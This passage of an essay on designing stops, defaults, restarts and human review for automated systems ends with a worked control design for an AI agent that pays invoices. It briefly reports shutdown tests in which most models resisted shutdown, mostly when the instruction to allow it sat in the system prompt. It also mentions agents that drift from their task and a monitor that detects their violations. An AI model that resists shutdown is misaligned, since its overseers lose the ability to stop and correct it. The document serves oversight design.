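5. **Restart.** The FAA lifted its order, but each aircraft stayed on the ground until its operator had made the published corrections.

The FAA made the return depend on proof that the risk had gone, not on a set date or the end of the accident investigation. Regulators used judgement to decide which corrections were needed, and each aircraft then faced a fixed test of whether its operator had made them. The FAA had used the same method in 2013, when it grounded the Boeing 787 after two battery incidents until operators modified the battery system in an approved way. A restart can therefore follow a rule once people have diagnosed the fault and written the rule.

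### A stopped train that was not safe

Grounding an aircraft costs airlines money, but a parked aircraft harms nobody. The oil train at Lac-Mégantic was also parked, but it depended on its air brakes because the engineer had applied too few hand brakes to hold it without them. Firefighters made the train unsafe when they shut down the burning locomotive that supplied the air brakes.

Engineers can reduce this danger by designing systems to go to a safe state when they lose power. Shutdown valves in process plants commonly work this way. Enough hand brakes would have held the train, because they don't depend on the engine. Canada's transport department responded with rules for securing stopped trains. For example, it prohibited railways from leaving a locomotive coupled to loaded tank cars of dangerous goods unattended on a main track.

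Switching off an AI agent may leave behind scheduled tasks and instructions that other programs will still carry out. Before choosing how to stop a system, a designer therefore has to list what it supplies to everything else and what will keep happening after it stops.

### Slowing before stopping

In an ordinary stop, an escalator on the Washington Metro slows to a halt within 60 inches so that riders do not pitch forward. The emergency button stops it at once. Slowing first suits a hazard that grows slowly, or a signal too weak to justify a full stop. It is appropriate only if the system is safe at low speed, which an escalator is not when a rider's clothing is caught in the steps, because every further inch does harm.

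Regulators can restrict a system instead of stopping it. In December 2023 the US road safety regulator recalled about two million Teslas over their Autosteer feature. The recall was a software update that added alerts and restrictions, and the cars stayed on the road. Two months earlier, California had stopped Cruise's driverless taxis by suspending the company's permits after one of the taxis dragged a pedestrian.

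An operator can slow an AI agent by removing some of its tools or permissions. This may help when an agent drifts from its task through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a monitor by Aditya Dhodapkar and Farhaan Pishori that detected 94.7% of violations with an average warning of 3.7 steps. That is enough time to restrict an agent whose steps take minutes, but perhaps not one that takes several steps a second.

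### Acts that people can undo

Another approach is to let a machine carry out reversible actions but have a person review irreversible ones first. This requires a record of what the machine did and someone who will notice a mistake while it can still be undone. Shneiderman observes that after a flash crash, market managers with adequate trading logs can often repair the damage.

An action labelled "reversible" can still cause lasting harm. A benefits agency can restore a frozen payment a week later, but it cannot undo an eviction that happened in the meantime. Speed also matters, because a system can take many actions before anyone can intervene. Perez imagines an agent that sells a client's investments faster than the client can read the confirmations. The client could buy everything back, but this would be slow and expensive and would not fully restore the original position. A designer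 therefore has to judge reversibility from the position of the person a mistake would harm, and for a whole series of actions as well as for each one.

### Who may stop and who may resume

The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book authorised everyone likely to be near an obstruction, from guards to gatekeepers, to place detonators on the line, and required them to carry detonators on duty. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then go forward cautiously. If he received no further signal, he had to treat that as a danger signal.

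Giving many people the authority to stop operations makes sense because one person may be the only witness to a hazard. Resuming requires confidence that nobody has found a remaining hazard, so a few people who receive everyone's reports should make that decision. This difference resembles a plant's voting rules, which may let any one sensor trip the system.

As with sensors, false trips become more frequent when more people can each trigger a stop. If 100 employees can stop a production line and each does so needlessly once every ten years, the line stops needlessly ten times a year. Giving many people this authority therefore suits systems in which a needless stop is cheap and safe. California leaves refinery shutdown orders to a qualified operator because a needless shutdown can be expensive or dangerous.

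Fear of false trips can also stop the arrangement from working. Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it expected pranksters to press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider's clothing got caught in an escalator and strangled them.

Letting only one person restart a system creates two risks. If that person is unreachable, a short stop becomes a long one. If they lose money while the system is idle, they may restart it too soon, which is also a weakness of Conitzer's shutdown valve.

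### If nobody answers in time

A person can keep the decision while a timer determines what happens if no answer comes. The designer then has to choose the default. With p as the chance that the act is harmful, and L and C as in the earlier cost comparison, blocking is the better default when:

pL > (1 − p)C

The 1898 railway rule fits this formula, because a needless delay did far less harm than a collision. Michigan's MiDAS instead treated silence as evidence of fraud. A safe default leaves things as they are until somebody answers, without treating silence as evidence about the person who has not answered.

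The question must also reach someone who can answer it, and the default action when nobody answers must not reward people for preventing an answer. If a bank releases transfers that nobody has reviewed by Monday, fraudsters will submit theirs late on Friday. Unreviewed transfers will then be more likely to be fraudulent than the rest, so a default based on the average for all transfers will be too lenient.

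### Checking a sample afterwards

When there are too many decisions to review, people can check a sample. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But if only one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, a sample of that size has a 3% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore a good way to find a common fault, such as Robodebt's income averaging, but is unlikely to prevent a rare disaster.

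The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, also notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that sampled review comes after the decision has taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends samples that represent different groups of people, with more frequent checks where the risk or the system's uncertainty is high.

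Organisations can also test the reviewers. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats into the X-ray images that security screeners examine, and immediately tells the screeners whether they found or missed them. The screeners get practice at detecting threats that rarely occur, and their employer can measure how often they miss them, which it cannot do from an override rate.

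### What is the person there to do?

All these arrangements put a person somewhere, but laws that require one often leave the purpose unstated. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers should name the role before they require the human. They distinguish nine roles, which can overlap:

| Role | What the person is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, adapt a general result to one case, or counter bias |
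| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody has done something about the risk |
| Friction | Slow the system down |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job in existence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system |

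A person's role in an automated decision determines what power and knowledge they need. To correct errors, they must be able to change the result. If they only explain the decision, they need to know how the machine reached it, but they don't need the power to change it. An employee whose only purpose is to give the public someone to blame doesn't need any power over the decision either.

Crootof and colleagues illustrate the last possibility with the collision of the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain. The captain had switched an error-prone steering system to manual mode, unaware that this removed safeguards and let sailors transfer control between stations without noticing. The indicator showing which station was steering was too small for either helmsman to realise that the wrong one had control. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to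 a modified version of the same system.

Crootof and colleagues want governments to regulate the whole system of people and machines, as American railway rules already do. Designers of certain automatic train controls must keep the operator involved for at least 30 minutes at a time, prevent excessive reliance on the machine, and give adequate warning before the operator has to act. Unlike a rule that merely requires a human, these rules address the loss of attention and skill that Bainbridge described.

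The EDPS takes four conditions for effective oversight from work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues. The overseer must have:

- a means of intervening in the system and overriding it
- the information needed to evaluate its decisions
- the freedom to override it when appropriate
- intentions that fit the job, such as a wish to treat people fairly

Formal authority to override a system meets only some of the requirements on this list. From 2014 to 2019, advisers in Polish job centres could override a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories. But they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

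The condition about intentions is probably the hardest to meet. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that protection. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiment supports the claim that a badly motivated overseer is a poor safeguard, but it did not test whether oversight works when all four conditions hold.

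### Keeping control of a highly automated system

Shneiderman thinks combining high automation with high human control matters most for complex tasks that people do not yet understand well. A surgical robot, for example, automates fine movement so that a surgeon can cut more precisely. He also warns against too much human control. A breath-testing lock stops a drunk driver from starting a car, and automatic controls stop a train driver from speeding round a curve.

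His framework is conceptual, and he supports it with examples of this kind rather than a controlled comparison. The examples are persuasive when the person and the machine do different parts of the work. When both are involved in the same decision, as on China Airlines Flight 140, designers still have to decide which one prevails.

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) proposes interfaces that let people temporarily change an automated process. The simplest interventions are pausing the process or rejecting its decision. With more effort, users can take over or alter the decision in detail, or change the data, thresholds or rules for a limited time. They can also experiment. For example, if an AI system predicts that a pump will fail, a plant operator with a spare ready might leave the pump running to see whether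 it does.

The temporary change expires after a set time or event, and the interface makes this clear, so nobody has to remember to switch the automation back on. Herrmann adds that people who constantly intervene should replace or reconfigure the system. The proposal rests on earlier literature and examples of possible uses. A temporary change could expire at a bad moment, so the person who made it needs a way to extend it.

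Most automated systems act unless somebody interrupts them, but Liu (2026), in *LERA*, wants them blocked until somebody permits the action. One layer of the design is for judging whether the system may act, and a separate gate stays closed until it receives a valid signal from that layer. Liu accepts delay in order to keep people responsible for irreversible actions.

The paper reports no implementation or test, and it does not address the quality of the judgement, so a tired official who approves everything would satisfy the gate. Blocking by default is also safe only where doing nothing is safe, which is not the case for a pacemaker or for the locomotive that kept the train's brakes on at Lac-Mégantic. The idea is more useful for selected acts, such as sending money to a new account, than as a principle for every automated system.

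### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to check invoices, change supplier records and release payments. Herrmann discusses a similar case, in which one AI system decides to reorder goods and another may choose the supplier, but a person can adjust the order first. Payments are a harder case because money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered.

The first question is when a review is worth its cost. As before, let m be the share of harmful cases that the reviewer misses. If each review costs r in staff time, it pays for itself when:

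p(1 − m)L > r

Suppose a review costs 10 and the officer catches 80% of frauds. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent when the supplier's bank account has not changed, review pays for itself on payments above 12,500. If one in 50 is fraudulent just after a change of account, the threshold drops to 625.

The default needs a separate calculation. If holding a good payment costs 50 in late fees and extra work, holding is the better default above 49,950 for an unchanged account and above 2,450 for a new one. These invented figures lead to the following design:

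| Act | Trigger | Decider | Time limit and default | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice with the order and delivery record | Price or quantity differs by more than 2% | Agent if they match, otherwise the buyer | Three working days, then the invoice stays unpaid | Agent checks the corrected record |
| Change a supplier's postal address | Error found in a weekly sample | Agent, with staff checking the sample | No wait before the change | Staff restore the old address from the log |
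| Change a supplier's bank account or phone number | Every request | Two employees, working separately | Two working days, then the old record stays and payments wait | Both employees approve the change |
| Pay up to 12,500 into an unchanged account | Week's payments to that supplier pass 12,500 | Agent below the weekly limit, finance officer above it | One working day for the officer, then hold | Officer clears the held payments |
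| Pay more than 12,500 into an unchanged account | Every payment | Finance officer | One working day, then pay up to 50,000 and hold anything larger | Officer or a deputy releases it |
| Pay into an account changed in the past 30 days | Every payment | Finance officer | One working day, then hold | Officer confirms the account with the supplier |
| Stop all payments | Hourly total reaches three times its usual peak, or any accounts employee presses stop | Machine or that employee | Immediate | Finance director, after staff find the cause and check the queue |

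The agent can match invoices alone because a wrong match does no harm until somebody pays. A supplier's phone number gets the same protection as its bank account, because a fraudster who changes the number first can answer the call meant to confirm a new account. Two employees review each change without knowing each other's decision, and one of them phones the supplier on the number already on file. The EDPS recommends this form of double-checking because the first opinion cannot influence the second.

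For new accounts, the design departs from the formula and holds every unanswered payment. The formula would let an unanswered payment of 1,000 go through, so a fraudster who knew this would have an incentive to send requests on public holidays. Similarly, the weekly total stops a supplier, or an agent that has drifted, from splitting a large payment into several small ones.

The controls have to be outside the agent. Perez points out that a model's output takes effect only when another program carries it out. In this design, a separate payment service holds the bank credentials and does not release a payment without the required approval. A written instruction to the agent would be much weaker. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, most models were more likely to resist shutdown when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing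 instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

A full stop withdraws the agent's permission to release money but lets it keep matching invoices. The payment service must also hold queued payments, and staff must ask the bank to cancel scheduled transfers. The finance director then restarts payments, beginning with small ones. As Herrmann suggests, if the company expects unusual invoices at the end of the year, the finance officer can lower the approval limit for a fortnight.

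These boundaries depend on facts such as recovery and fraud rates. If the bank could recover 90% of each fraudulent payment, the loss from each would fall to a tenth and the review limit would rise from 12,500 to 125,000. If fraud on unchanged accounts became five times as common, the limit would fall to 2,500.

A hospital buying medicine would need a different default. If holding a legitimate payment could interrupt deliveries and cost 5,000, the default under the formula would be to pay almost any unanswered invoice from an established supplier. Appointing a deputy who can answer when the finance officer is away would be safer, because the default would then rarely apply.

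The officer's workload matters as much as the money. An officer with 400 approvals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. If rushing reduces the share of frauds caught from 80% to 20%, review is worth its cost only for payments above 50,000. The company should then send the officer fewer payments or employ another reviewer.

It also has to find out whether the reviews are any good. A genuine supplier will eventually complain if its money went to someone else, so frauds that the officer approved tend to come to light. Refused payments need a follow-up call to establish whether the refusal stopped a fraud or only delayed an honest supplier.
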